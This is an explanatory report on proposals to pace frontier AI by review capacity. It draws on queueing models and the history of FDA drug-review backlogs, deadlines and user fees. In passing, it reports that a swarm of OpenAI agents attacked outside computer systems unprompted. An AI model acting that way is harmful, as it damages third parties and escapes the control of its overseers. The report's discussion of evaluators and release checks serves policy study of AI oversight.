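# Review backlogs and delegated certification as precedents for pacing AI by oversight capacity

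## How review capacity can limit the pace of a technology

Pacing by oversight capacity is the proposal that companies should develop frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, no faster than people can check them for safety. The developer can test a model before release, outside evaluators can examine it, or a government body can review it. No country has yet applied this rule to its AI industry. But makers of medicines, new chemicals, nuclear reactors and aircraft have had to go through official review for decades, and in each field the reviewers at some point fell behind or critics accused them of causing delays. These four histories are the natural place to look for evidence of how such a system works when reviewers are overloaded.

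### The pacing proposal

In AI policy, "pacing" means deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities. The introduction to Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, a discussion from the think tank Institute for Progress, gives that definition and identifies the main dispute as whether to curb recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design better AI.

During 2026 the idea spread from the AI industry's critics to its leaders. In June OpenAI called for an international body that could slow frontier development when needed so that safety work "can keep pace", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, because no company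 under competitive pressure will do it alone. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, with a rough tally that put the signatories at about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division. The signatories included chief scientists and company founders.

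Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities now "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and third-party evaluators would confirm that they had done so, but training would not halt. His plan starts with evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee, then moves to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then to agreements with authoritarian governments. The same month, in a letter on the site of the New York State Assembly (2026),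 the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate on pacing.

When a developer needs outsiders to confirm its work before it takes the next step, its speed depends on review capacity, which is the number of applications a reviewing body can decide in a given time at a given level of care. Neither the July statement nor Amodei's essay ties the speed of AI to the number of reviewers, but the link follows from the requirement that outsiders confirm the work.

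Some critics think slowing down misses the point. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked, in comments that thezvi reproduced, how oversight would solve the problem. His question matters most here, because careful reviews protect nobody if the reviewers lack a test that detects the danger. One signatory from Google DeepMind acknowledged that testers can establish whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Precedents from older fields can't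 resolve this question, but they can show how a review system with usable tests performs when it has more work than its staff can handle.

Amodei cited as a precedent the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The review of drugs, chemicals, reactors and aircraft is a closer precedent, because the reviewer can hold a product back. Most of these fields use permit-based review, in which a company may not sell or use a product until an authority has approved it. Legislators set up these reviews to keep dangerous products out, and any slowing was a side effect, usually an unwelcome one, whereas advocates of pacing AI want the slowing itself.

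### Review as a queue

If a review body receives even slightly more applications than it can decide, its backlog grows for as long as the shortfall lasts. Suppose that companies file 100 applications a year and the reviewers decide 90. After five years the backlog (applications received but not yet decided, beyond those under normal review) is 50. The reviewers need 50/90 of a year to work through it, so a company that files at that point waits nearly seven months before anyone opens its file. After ten years the wait is over thirteen months.

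Raising review capacity to match demand does not clear an existing backlog. If the reviewers now raise their output to 100 applications a year, the backlog stays at 50 and each new applicant still waits six months. To clear it in five years, they must decide 110 a year, more than they will need to afterwards. A legislature that funds the reviewers only for the expected number of applications therefore makes the delay permanent.

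Delay also arises where capacity exceeds demand. Applications come in bunches and some take much longer than others. A reviewer who sits idle in a quiet week cannot save that week for a busy one. The simplest mathematical model of such a random queue gives the mean time from filing to decision as

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both quantities counted per year and the answer in years. For a body that can decide 100 applications a year, the results are these:

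| Applications filed per year | Mean time from filing to decision | Mean number pending |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 18 days | 4 |
| 90 | 37 days | 9 |
| 95 | 73 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 year | 99 |

In every row, the review itself takes under four days on average, and the rest of the time is spent waiting. Going from 80 applications to 99 raises the workload by about a quarter but makes the delay twenty times as long. Conversely, with 99 applications a year, raising capacity from 100 to 105 cuts the mean time from a year to about two months.

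The formula rests on strong assumptions. Applications arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate below capacity, and no applicant gives up. A single team reviews them one at a time, and review times vary randomly around their average, following an exponential distribution. If arrivals reach or exceed capacity, there is no stable average and the queue grows without limit, as in the first example. The figures are also long-run averages. A queue at 99 per cent of capacity that starts out empty needs many decades to settle at a mean of one year, by which time any real agency would have new staff and new rules. Real agencies also run many reviews in parallel and prioritise some over others. The exact numbers therefore do not apply to a drug or reactor regulator, but a regulator with little spare capacity will still produce long delays well before arrivals exceed what it can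 handle.

### Lags and rate limits

Whether a delay slows a technology depends on where in the process it occurs. A fixed review period after a product is finished makes each product arrive later but doesn't change the rate of progress. Suppose a company finishes one new product each January and the review takes six months. Customers get each product in July, half a year late, but they still get one a year, and in ten years they receive as many improvements as they would have without the review.

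Unlike a lag, a cap on the number of reviews limits the rate of release. If evaluators can examine two models a year and developers finish four, two reach the public and two join the queue, so the gap between what exists and what people may use widens every year. Overload can turn a lag into a rate limit without any change in the law. While reviewers have spare capacity, review only delays a product. Once applications exceed capacity, the industry can release only as many products as reviewers can decide on, however many it invents.

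This distinction matters more for AI than for most products because an AI model can help make its successor. A review before release delays customers' access, as when officials delayed the full rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which Nolan described. It need not delay internal deployment, the developer's use of its own model inside the company. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk made the same distinction in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If research does continue, a check at release would only delay public access, and the developer could use the unreleased model to help build the next one in the meantime.

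A fixed delay can slow AI progress if it applies before each new model can be used to help develop the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation that would include such a speed limit. Anthropic adopted a small version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to improve future models. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

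In another invented example, each generation takes 120 days to produce the next. A 14-day wait then stretches the cycle to at most 134 days and slows progress by about a tenth, while a 90-day wait stretches it to at most 210 days and slows progress by over 40 per cent. The same wait slows progress more when the cycle is shorter, so if the cycle shrinks to 30 days, even a 14-day wait slows it by nearly a third. These are upper limits, since researchers can carry on with the previous model while they wait. Häggström called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and his argument began from the optimistic supposition that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 90-day waits would total about a year and a half.

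### What an overloaded reviewer can do

When applications exceed review capacity, the simplest response is to let applicants wait. This keeps reviews as careful as before, but the delay harms applicants and anyone who would have benefited from their products. Long delays also eventually limit the backlog, because companies that expect them file fewer applications. The size of the backlog then understates the problem, since it doesn't include products that companies never developed.

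Legislators can instead fund more review capacity, either from general taxation or through user fees, which applicants pay to the body that reviews them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged user fees since 1992. Funding more capacity is the only response that increases the number of careful reviews, but it takes time because the reviewing body has to recruit and train people. User fees also make that body depend on the companies it reviews for part of its income.

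A third option is a review clock, a deadline set by law or agreement for the reviewer to act. A clock doesn't add capacity, so if companies file 100 applications a year and careful reviewers can decide 90, the reviewers must hurry, turn applications away, or miss the deadline. The default rule determines what happens to a product if the deadline passes without a decision. If the product may proceed, overload sends unreviewed products to market. If it must wait, overload lengthens the queue and the deadline is closer to a target. Under some rules, a missed deadline has no legal effect. Two clocks of equal length can therefore have opposite effects on safety. Anthropic's November measures illustrate the difference. The 14-day wait, as worded, ends after 14 days whether or not an evaluator has found anything. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six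 weeks, and according to The Straits Times it will extend that delay if its safety and security progress falls short. The default in that case is to wait, although the company judges its own progress.

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets outside people, often the applicant's own employees, make compliance findings on its behalf, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with Boeing's staff. Delegation appeals to an overloaded agency because the supply of reviewers grows with the industry and the delegates know the product. But the delegates may also answer to the company whose product they are judging, and the regulator has to use some of its own review capacity to supervise them.

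The reviewer can also lower the standard openly, through a rule that exempts a class of products or requires less evidence. The standard can also fall without anyone deciding to lower it. If reviewers spend a tenth less time on each file, 90 decisions a year become 100 and the backlog stops growing, with no new staff and no change in the rules. This looks the same as a gain in efficiency in the agency's figures on speed, so the definition of review capacity has to include the level of care.

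Finally, the queue may get shorter because some of the work bypasses the reviewer. Legislators can open a route through a different authority, and companies can take a product to another country or keep it for their own use.

### Was review the binding constraint?

Complaints about slow reviewers are common in all four fields, but neither complaints nor a long queue proves that review was the binding constraint, the step that sets the pace of the whole process. If companies can develop only 60 products a year and reviewers can decide on 90, hiring more reviewers will not bring more products to market in the long run, even if each review takes a year. The limit may instead be customers' money, factories or the underlying science. A rise in output after a reform is better evidence than the complaints before it, provided that nothing else changed at the same time. A fall in review times is weaker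 evidence, because products may reach the market sooner without any increase in how many arrive each year.

The other half of the test is what was lost by easing the constraint. This is harder to measure than delay, because the harm from a hurried decision may appear years later and may have other causes. A fair comparison needs records of how products fared under both the slower and the faster system, and it has to count the people who went without a useful product during the wait.

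The same test serves the opposite purpose in pacing AI. Reformers in the older fields looked for the binding constraint in order to remove it, while advocates of pacing want review to be that constraint when capabilities advance faster than safety work. Every response to overload except waiting therefore threatens their purpose to some degree. Adding reviewers lets AI move faster but keeps the checks intact, so it is less of a threat than lowering the standard or approving by default.

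## The FDA's drug review backlog before 1992

In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug as a sweet syrup made with a poisonous solvent, and the syrup killed 107 people. Companies did not then have to show that a medicine was safe. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug by default.

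### Thalidomide and the 60-day clock

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the agency as a reviewer in August 1960. In a memoir that the FDA published, she described how the staff handled this default. On the 59th day after each application arrived, they received a reminder to make sure that anyone with concerns had written to the company. She understood that one drug had once got through review because nobody acted in time. Bren (2001) counted only seven full-time and four part-time physicians reviewing drugs in 1960. The pay was low, and drug companies hired reviewers away.

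A reviewer could refuse a drug only by proving it unsafe, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* But she could declare the application incomplete. The agency then treated it as withdrawn, and a new 60-day period began when the company resubmitted it with more data.

Kelsey did this repeatedly with thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe. The Richardson-Merrell company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in September 1960, and her supervisors gave the file to her, their newest reviewer, because they expected an easy case. Kelsey and the chemist and pharmacologist who worked with her all found gaps. The toxicity studies were too short, the company had little data on how the body absorbed the drug, and many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The company sent more material, the reviewers found it insufficient, and the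 review period started again.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for long periods. She asked Richardson-Merrell about it, and then about the drug's effects in pregnancy, which the company had hardly studied. In November a German paediatrician traced a wave of severe birth defects to thalidomide, and Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application the following spring. The drug deformed an estimated 10,000 children in 46 countries, including 17 children in the United States. The review had blocked sales there but not trials, in which the company had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets through over 1,000 doctors.

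This success depended on a reviewer with time to spare. Thalidomide was only Kelsey's second application, so she had no backlog, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’*. To keep a drug off the market under the 1938 rule, someone had to read each new submission and write a specific objection within 60 days. An overloaded agency could have missed that deadline and let the drug onto the market without anyone deciding that it was safe.

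### The 1962 amendments

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments after the scandal, and President Kennedy signed them in October 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to obtain patients' informed consent to trials and report adverse reactions to the FDA.

The amendments also reversed the default, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA had approved it. The agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer a hearing on its deficiencies, though the agency and the applicant could agree to extend the period. If the deadline passed without a decision, the drug stayed off the market.

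The work also grew. Kelsey remembered the thalidomide application as four volumes, each about as thick as a big-city telephone directory. She said later applications ran to 150 or 200 volumes or more, partly because companies had to prove that their drugs worked. The agency also had to oversee tests of new drugs in people, and it reviewed over 13,500 applications for such tests between the change in the law and 1980.

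### How long approval took

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, followed the 132 new drug applications that companies submitted in 1975. According to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980), the FDA had approved 69 of them by the end of May 1979, after a mean of 20 months, and only one within six months. The FDA's own mean was 34 months for the 80 applications it approved in fiscal 1978. In testimony to Congress in 1979, GAO explained that this figure included applications submitted several years earlier. GAO's 20-month mean understates the delay because it leaves out any 1975 application still waiting at the end of May 1979.

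Olson (2002), a health policy researcher at Yale, gives a mean review time of about two and a half years for 1980 to 1992. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, calculated both means and medians from FDA data on new drugs and biological medicines. The medians are lower because a few very slow reviews pull up the mean. GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995), which drew on confidential files, groups applications by the year companies submitted them.

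| Applications counted | Mean months to approval | Median months to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted in 1975, approved by May 1979 | 20 | – |
| Approved in fiscal 1978 | 34 | – |
| New drugs and biological medicines, 1979–86 | 34 | 27 |
| New drugs and biological medicines, 1987–92 | 28 | 24 |
| Submitted in 1987, approved by May 1995 | 33 | – |
| Submitted in 1992, approved by May 1995 | 19 | – |

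Sources disagree about whether FDA drug reviews were getting slower or faster before 1992. Woodcock and Junod, in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, a history on the FDA's site, write that review times grew steadily longer in the 1980s. Berndt and colleagues found that approval times had been falling by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1979. The Berndt figures are the better evidence because they come from individual approvals, but even they show approvals taking several times as long as the law allowed.

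### Why the agency missed its deadline

Olson writes that the FDA seldom if ever met the 180-day target, and suggests this was partly because the law contained nothing to encourage or force it to. When the agency missed the target, the drug kept waiting for a decision. An applicant could refuse to extend the review period, but the agency could then respond with a formal notice of the application's deficiencies, so most companies had little to gain by refusing.

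Managers inside the agency had little control over the timetable either. A division might take years to get to an application, or put it aside while one group of specialists waited for another. One manager told Woodcock and Junod that before 1992 nobody considered the review process manageable. The agency's funding was also uncertain. From 1985 the Reagan administration regularly proposed replacing part of the FDA's budget with user fees. Congress refused and restored the funds, but sometimes so late that the agency sent its employees letters warning of possible layoffs.

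### The drug lag

Critics called the late arrival of medicines in the United States the "drug lag". William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, popularised the term in the early 1970s by comparing the new drugs that reached the American and British markets between 1962 and 1971. Nearly four times as many became available only in Britain as only in the United States. The main weakness of his method is that it counts drugs without measuring their value to patients. A drug missing from American pharmacies might have had an equally good substitute there, and Britain's earlier access to thalidomide would have counted as an advantage under the same method.

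In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs the 1962 law had prevented. He modelled the number of new drugs introduced each year before 1962, mainly from the size of the market, and projected the model forward. Actual introductions after 1962 were less than half of the projection, and he attributed the shortfall to the law. Critics objected that other changes could have contributed. New drugs also became scarcer in other countries, thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries. Even if Peltzman was right, his estimate covers all the effects of the stricter standard, including those unrelated to slow reviews. Expensive efficacy trials would have reduced the number of new drugs even if the FDA had decided every application on the day it arrived.

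GAO's 1980 report separates the two better, because all nine foreign countries the auditors visited also required proof of safety and efficacy. All but Sweden approved drugs considerably faster than the United States. Of 14 important drugs the auditors selected, 13 reached at least one foreign market before the American one. Propranolol, a major advance against high blood pressure, was available in Britain more than seven years earlier. The auditors had no legal access to foreign files and relied on interviews, so they could not check whether reviewers abroad were equally careful. They found practices that might explain the speed, such as expert committees whose standing protected the regulator from political attack, and better monitoring of drugs after approval.

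### Pressure from patients and companies

People had complained about slow drug reviews well before the 1980s. A 1979 article in the magazine *Regulation* counted eleven earlier public inquiries into the subject. AIDS made the problem urgent in the 1980s, because many patients would die before a normal review ended and were willing to accept more risk. Protesters carried tombstones and lay down as if dead in front of the FDA's headquarters. Woodcock and Junod write that the epidemic led FDA staff to see faster approval as another way of protecting public health. Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Henry Waxman also came to regard delays as harmful.

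The FDA estimated in the late 1980s that each month of review delay cost a drug's manufacturer $10 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008). Yet drug companies had long opposed paying fees for faster reviews because they expected the Treasury to keep the money. They dropped their opposition when the FDA agreed to review deadlines and Congress agreed that the fees would add to the agency's budget. These agreements led to the user fee law of 1992.

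### Were there too few reviewers?

The FDA blamed the delay on a shortage of staff. The best evidence for this is Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's (2003) study of 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies. Congress had begun to pay for more reviewers about five years before the fee law took effect, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's article on the same research, *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003).

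The timing fits GAO's 1995 figures. Within two years of submission, the FDA had approved 23 per cent of the applications from 1987 and 39 per cent of those from 1992. This comparison is fairer than the means in the table, because the count ended sooner after 1992 and so could miss more of that year's slow approvals. But companies also submitted fewer applications, 103 in 1992 against 142 in 1987, so the workload fell by over a quarter while the staff grew. The FDA also decided some of the 1992 applications after the fee law had passed.

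Olson reached a different conclusion. From 1971 until the reform, years with more staff tended to have longer reviews, and several budget increases brought little improvement. In a statistical model that allowed for budgets, staff and the number of applications, she still found that the 1992 reform shortened reviews by 34 to 35 per cent. She infers that the agency had lacked both the means and the incentive to work faster. Her comparison of staff and speed is weak evidence, since Congress may have funded more reviewers because the work was getting harder, but the result from her model is harder to dismiss. Carpenter and colleagues' data include many years after 1992, when staff numbers rose and new deadlines applied at the same time.

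Another explanation for the backlog is that companies submitted incomplete applications. A former deputy in the FDA's drug centre told Woodcock and Junod that the agency "accepted half-baked NDAs [new drug applications] that evolved". Companies left blank pages for the results of unfinished studies, or added studies of new uses during the review. A badly organised application could take six or seven years. Companies submitted unfinished applications partly because they knew nobody would open the file soon, and they used the wait to finish it. The backlog therefore encouraged poor applications, which took longer to review and added to the backlog.

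GAO found that companies were responsible for only about 20 per cent of the elapsed time on applications submitted between 1987 and 1992 that won approval, but that share excludes the time reviewers spent on each revised version. It also found that two-thirds of the FDA's individual decisions on applications from 1987 to 1993 would have met the deadlines Congress later adopted, which were six months for important drugs and twelve for others. Approval could still take years because one application might go through several rounds of review, each with its own decision. Of the applications submitted up to 1992, 44 per cent had not won approval by May 1995. More reviewers could shorten each round, but reducing the number of rounds would have required better applications or clearer guidance. GAO had criticised the agency's guidelines as imprecise in 1980.

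Fear of blame may also have slowed reviewers. Berndt and colleagues summarise an argument made by Peltzman, Olson and Carpenter. Patients harmed by a bad drug are easy to identify, and Congress can punish the officials who approved it, whereas people who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that the delay is to blame. The agency had learned this lesson from thalidomide, when Kelsey received a presidential medal for holding the drug back. Woodcock and Junod concede that the FDA earned praise only for caution, though former reviewers told them that critics exaggerated the agency's indifference to new treatments.

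Caution of this kind is hard to measure. It may explain why reviews were slower than in countries with similar standards, but a constant fear of blame can't explain why they sped up before 1992. Either the fear eased under pressure from AIDS patients or something else changed. A change in priorities seems to have been part of the reason. Among the 1975 applications, important drugs often took about as long to review as drugs with little or no advantage over existing ones. The FDA, which did not yet charge user fees for drug reviews, then set targets for faster processing. GAO's *Speeding Up the Drug Review Process* (1981) found that important drugs submitted in fiscal 1979 and 1980 moved 36 per cent faster than those submitted in 1976 and 1977.

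Reviewers could also delay drugs without limiting how many reached the market. Between 1985 and 1992 the FDA approved 170 drugs with new active ingredients, by Olson's count, or about 21 a year. According to GAO data, companies submitted about 32 such drugs a year between 1987 and 1992, and 64 per cent of them had won approval by 1995, which also comes to about 21 a year. Approvals were therefore roughly keeping up with the supply of approvable drugs, so by this measure limited review capacity mostly delayed new drugs rather than reducing their number. The calculation leaves out drugs that companies never developed because they expected a long review.

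## User fees and review deadlines at the FDA since 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992 combined user fees with deadlines, addressing the two main explanations for slow drug reviews: too few reviewers and too little reason to hurry. The law expires every five years unless Congress renews it, as Congress last did in 2022.

### Fees in return for deadlines

Under the original law, a company paid a fee with each application and yearly fees for each factory and each drug it sold that had no generic competitor. An application with clinical data cost $100,000 in fiscal 1993 and $573,500 in fiscal 2004, according to Berndt and colleagues. By 2025 it cost over $4 million. Small firms and developers of drugs for rare diseases can get waivers or exemptions.

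The law lets the FDA collect fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of its ordinary appropriation on drug review, so that Congress cannot use the fees to replace taxpayers' money. At first this minimum was what the agency had spent in fiscal 1992, adjusted for inflation. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) found that the fees paid for 7 per cent of the cost of drug review in fiscal 1993 and nearly half in 2001. Over the same period the review staff grew from the equivalent of about 1,300 full-time employees to about 2,300. The agency expanded gradually, spending only $9 million of fee money in the first year, $40 million in the second and $74 million in the third.

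The deadlines appear in a letter from the health secretary to Congress, not in the law itself. The FDA works them out with the drug industry after hearing from patient and consumer groups. No law requires the agency to meet them, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out. But if the agency often missed them, companies and Congress would have a reason to let the fees lapse, and the agency could not then pay many of its reviewers.

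By fiscal 1997 the FDA was to review 90 per cent of standard applications within twelve months. For priority drugs, which promise a significant benefit over existing treatments, the limit was six months. The 1997 renewal shortened the standard period to ten months, phased in by 2002, and left the priority period at six. These are still the goals, but since 2012 the start of the review period has depended on the product. For a drug with a new active ingredient, or a new biological medicine, the period starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review, so the FDA's decision is due twelve months after submission for a standard drug and eight for a priority drug. For other new drug applications, the period starts when the FDA receives the application.

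The FDA meets its goal by sending any formal decision, whether it approves the drug or lists deficiencies that the company must correct first. The company may then correct them and resubmit, which starts a new review period. PDUFA left the 1962 default rule in place, so a drug stays off the market when the FDA misses a deadline, and a reviewer who runs out of time can send the application back instead of approving it.

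### How much faster approvals became

The 1992 agreement gave the FDA two years to clear the new drug applications that were already overdue, and the agency met that deadline. According to the GAO, the median approval time fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001 for standard drugs, and from 21 months to six for priority drugs. The drug lag also shrank, and nearly half of the new drugs that the FDA approved between 1996 and 1998 were launched first in the United States.

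Some of this improvement would probably have come without the law, because approval times had been falling since 1979. To estimate how much, Berndt and colleagues studied 662 approvals from 1979 onwards. They adjusted for the type of disease, whether the drug had priority, and whether it treated a rare condition, and measured whether the decline sped up after 1992.

Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002. If the old trend of 1.7 per cent a year had continued, they would have fallen only to 20.4. PDUFA thus accounts for about six of the ten months, which the economists round to two-thirds. (Their abstract gives the fall from 24.2 to 20.4 as 6 per cent, but it is about 16 per cent, as ten years of the old trend would produce.) Most of the effect came in the first five years. The model can't separate the effects of the new money and the new deadlines, because both arrived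 together. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued, although the FDA might have run out of easy improvements or come under more pressure from patients.

The deadlines shortened the FDA's reviews more reliably than they shortened the wait for approval. Of the standard drugs eventually approved under the first version of the law, only 14 per cent were approved within twelve months, compared with 20 per cent under the second. The slowest tenth still took at least 42 months under the first version and 36 under the second, although the agency was generally meeting its goals.

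Repeated rounds of review explain most of this gap. In 1998 the FDA approved 54 per cent of successful standard applications in the first round, but by 2001 only 37 per cent. Over the same few years, the median approval time for standard drugs with new active ingredients rose from 13 months to 20. GAO reported that both the FDA and the industry acknowledged the connection with the deadlines. Reviewers who found a problem late in the period could meet the goal by writing to the company, even if a few more weeks of discussion might have settled the matter. Some applications also deserved to go back, because companies had left out data or could not show that they could manufacture the product consistently. In 2012 the FDA and the industry added the 60 days before the clock starts, partly to reduce second rounds.

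A faster review also shortens only the last part of a drug's development. If a drug takes ten years to get from its first human trial to the market, the six-month reduction in review time that Berndt and colleagues credit to PDUFA shortens the total by 5 per cent. To speed up the earlier years as well, the 1997 renewal committed the FDA to meeting companies during their trials, answering their questions about trial design within 45 days, and responding within 30 days when they asked to restart a trial it had stopped.

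### The effect on reviewers and the rest of the agency

These promises added to the work. Companies requested about 1,200 to 1,500 meetings a year from 1999 to 2001. A typical meeting during clinical trials involved 17 reviewers, and the staff estimated that one covering every discipline took a total of 125 to 545 hours of work. Meanwhile, new drug applications fell from 121 in 1998 to 101 in 2001, so anyone counting only applications would have concluded that reviewers had less to do.

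Fee income fell short as the FDA's workload grew. Companies submitted fewer applications than the agency expected, and between 19 and 32 per cent of those were exempt from the fee or had a waiver. From 1998 to 2002 the agency collected about $57 million less than planned, and it used savings from earlier years to keep its reviewers. A regulator that charges mainly by the application can lose income in a slow year, but it can't dismiss experienced scientists and hire them back when applications pick up.

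FDA officials told GAO that reviewers were skipping training to meet the deadlines. The FDA recommended about 20 days of training a year. Reviewers in its drug centre averaged 19, but those in its centre for biological medicines averaged only 12. In an industry survey, 27 per cent of companies said that reviewers' lack of expertise had delayed approval, up from 17 per cent in 1995.

Many reviewers also left. From 1998 to 2000 the FDA lost 14.1 per cent of its mathematical statisticians a year, about twice the rate across the federal government and nearly four times the rate at the National Institutes of Health. It lost 10.5 per cent of its medical officers a year, compared with 9 per cent across the government. Chemists left at about the normal rate. GAO thought the heavier workload might have contributed, but it had no comparable figures from before 1992, and drug companies had been hiring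 away the FDA's reviewers since at least 1960. The FDA raised the pay of about 250 reviewers to keep them.

The FDA sped up drug reviews partly by drawing resources from its other work. Between fiscal 1992 and 2000 the agency gained 1,069 full-time posts in drug review and lost 1,165 everywhere else, so its total staff fell slightly. The other divisions, which oversee products such as food, medical devices and veterinary drugs, spent more dollars in 2000 than in 1992, but their share of the budget fell from 83 to 71 per cent. Inspections of medical device factories also declined.

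GAO traced this shift to two causes. The first was that Congress did not fund about $250 million in mandatory pay rises between 1994 and 2001, and the FDA covered them by cutting staff outside drug review. The second was the rule that protected the drug budget. The agency would lose the right to collect fees if it spent less than the minimum on drug review, and it could not calculate exactly what it had spent until the year ended, so it spent more than the law required every year, by as much as 23 per cent in 1996. Congress loosened the rule in 2002. The fees increased review capacity for drugs, but some of the increase came from other work that also protected the public.

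### Withdrawals and the deadline effect

Consumer groups suspected that faster reviews were letting more dangerous drugs through. GAO tested this by comparing safety withdrawals of drugs with new active ingredients. Companies withdrew six of the 193 that the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992 (3.1 per cent) and nine of the 259 it approved from 1993 to 2000 (3.5 per cent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

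When approvals are grouped into four-year periods, the rate rises from 1.6 per cent for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.3 per cent for those approved from 1997 to 2000, after Congress had renewed the law with shorter deadlines. But these percentages correspond to only two drugs and seven drugs. The FDA approved five of those seven in 1997, and the lengths of their reviews show that companies had submitted all five before the renewal took effect that October. The shorter deadlines therefore could not have caused the problems with these drugs. Their approval times ranged from 6 months to nearly 28, so speed is also a poor explanation for the group.

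Withdrawals are a crude measure of safety. The painkillers, diabetes drugs and antibiotics on GAO's list left the market for different reasons. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until safer alternatives arrived, while the antibiotic Raxar left after relatively few reports of harm because doctors already had good substitutes. Some drugs caused harm mainly when doctors prescribed them against the label's warnings. The dangers of drugs approved in 1999 or 2000 also had little time to emerge before GAO's count ended.

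In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues examined whether drugs approved just before a deadline had more problems than others, rather than whether drugs had become less safe since 1992. *Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008) reports that they used the approval times of all drugs with new active ingredients between 1950 and 2004. In the results they first published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). FDA staff challenged the data, and the researchers published a correction.

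Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined approvals up to 2008. Among priority drugs still under review, the rate of approval in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There was no such peak in the sixth month before 1992. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was twelve months, and the rate in the tenth month jumped after the deadline moved to ten. That shift is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) presents a mathematical model of an agency facing a time limit. In the model, deadlines also speed up decisions, but not in proportion to their length, so a small cut in the time allowed can have a large effect in one case and almost none in another.

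The 2012 study then compared the later records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, the year of submission and the company's experience. The table gives the odds of each problem for drugs approved in the two months before the deadline, relative to drugs approved at other times. The intervals are calculated from the study's coefficients and standard errors.

| Later event | Relative odds | 95 per cent interval |
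|---|---|---|
| New warning of the most serious kind on the label | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved just before a deadline also led to more safety alerts. The researchers suspect that the problems arise at the end of the review, when staff write the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA reviewers complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. If the researchers are right, the FDA might have approved the same drugs without deadlines, but with more time to write the labels, it could have warned doctors sooner about which patients were at risk.

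However, the deadline may not have caused these problems. Reviewers probably finish easy cases early and use all the time they have when a drug worries them. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. The researchers matched similar drugs to reduce this bias, but they had no measure of the reviewers' doubts. The comparison group also includes difficult drugs that missed the deadline or went through extra rounds of review, which would make the effect look smaller, so it isn't clear whether the comparison overstates or understates the effect overall.

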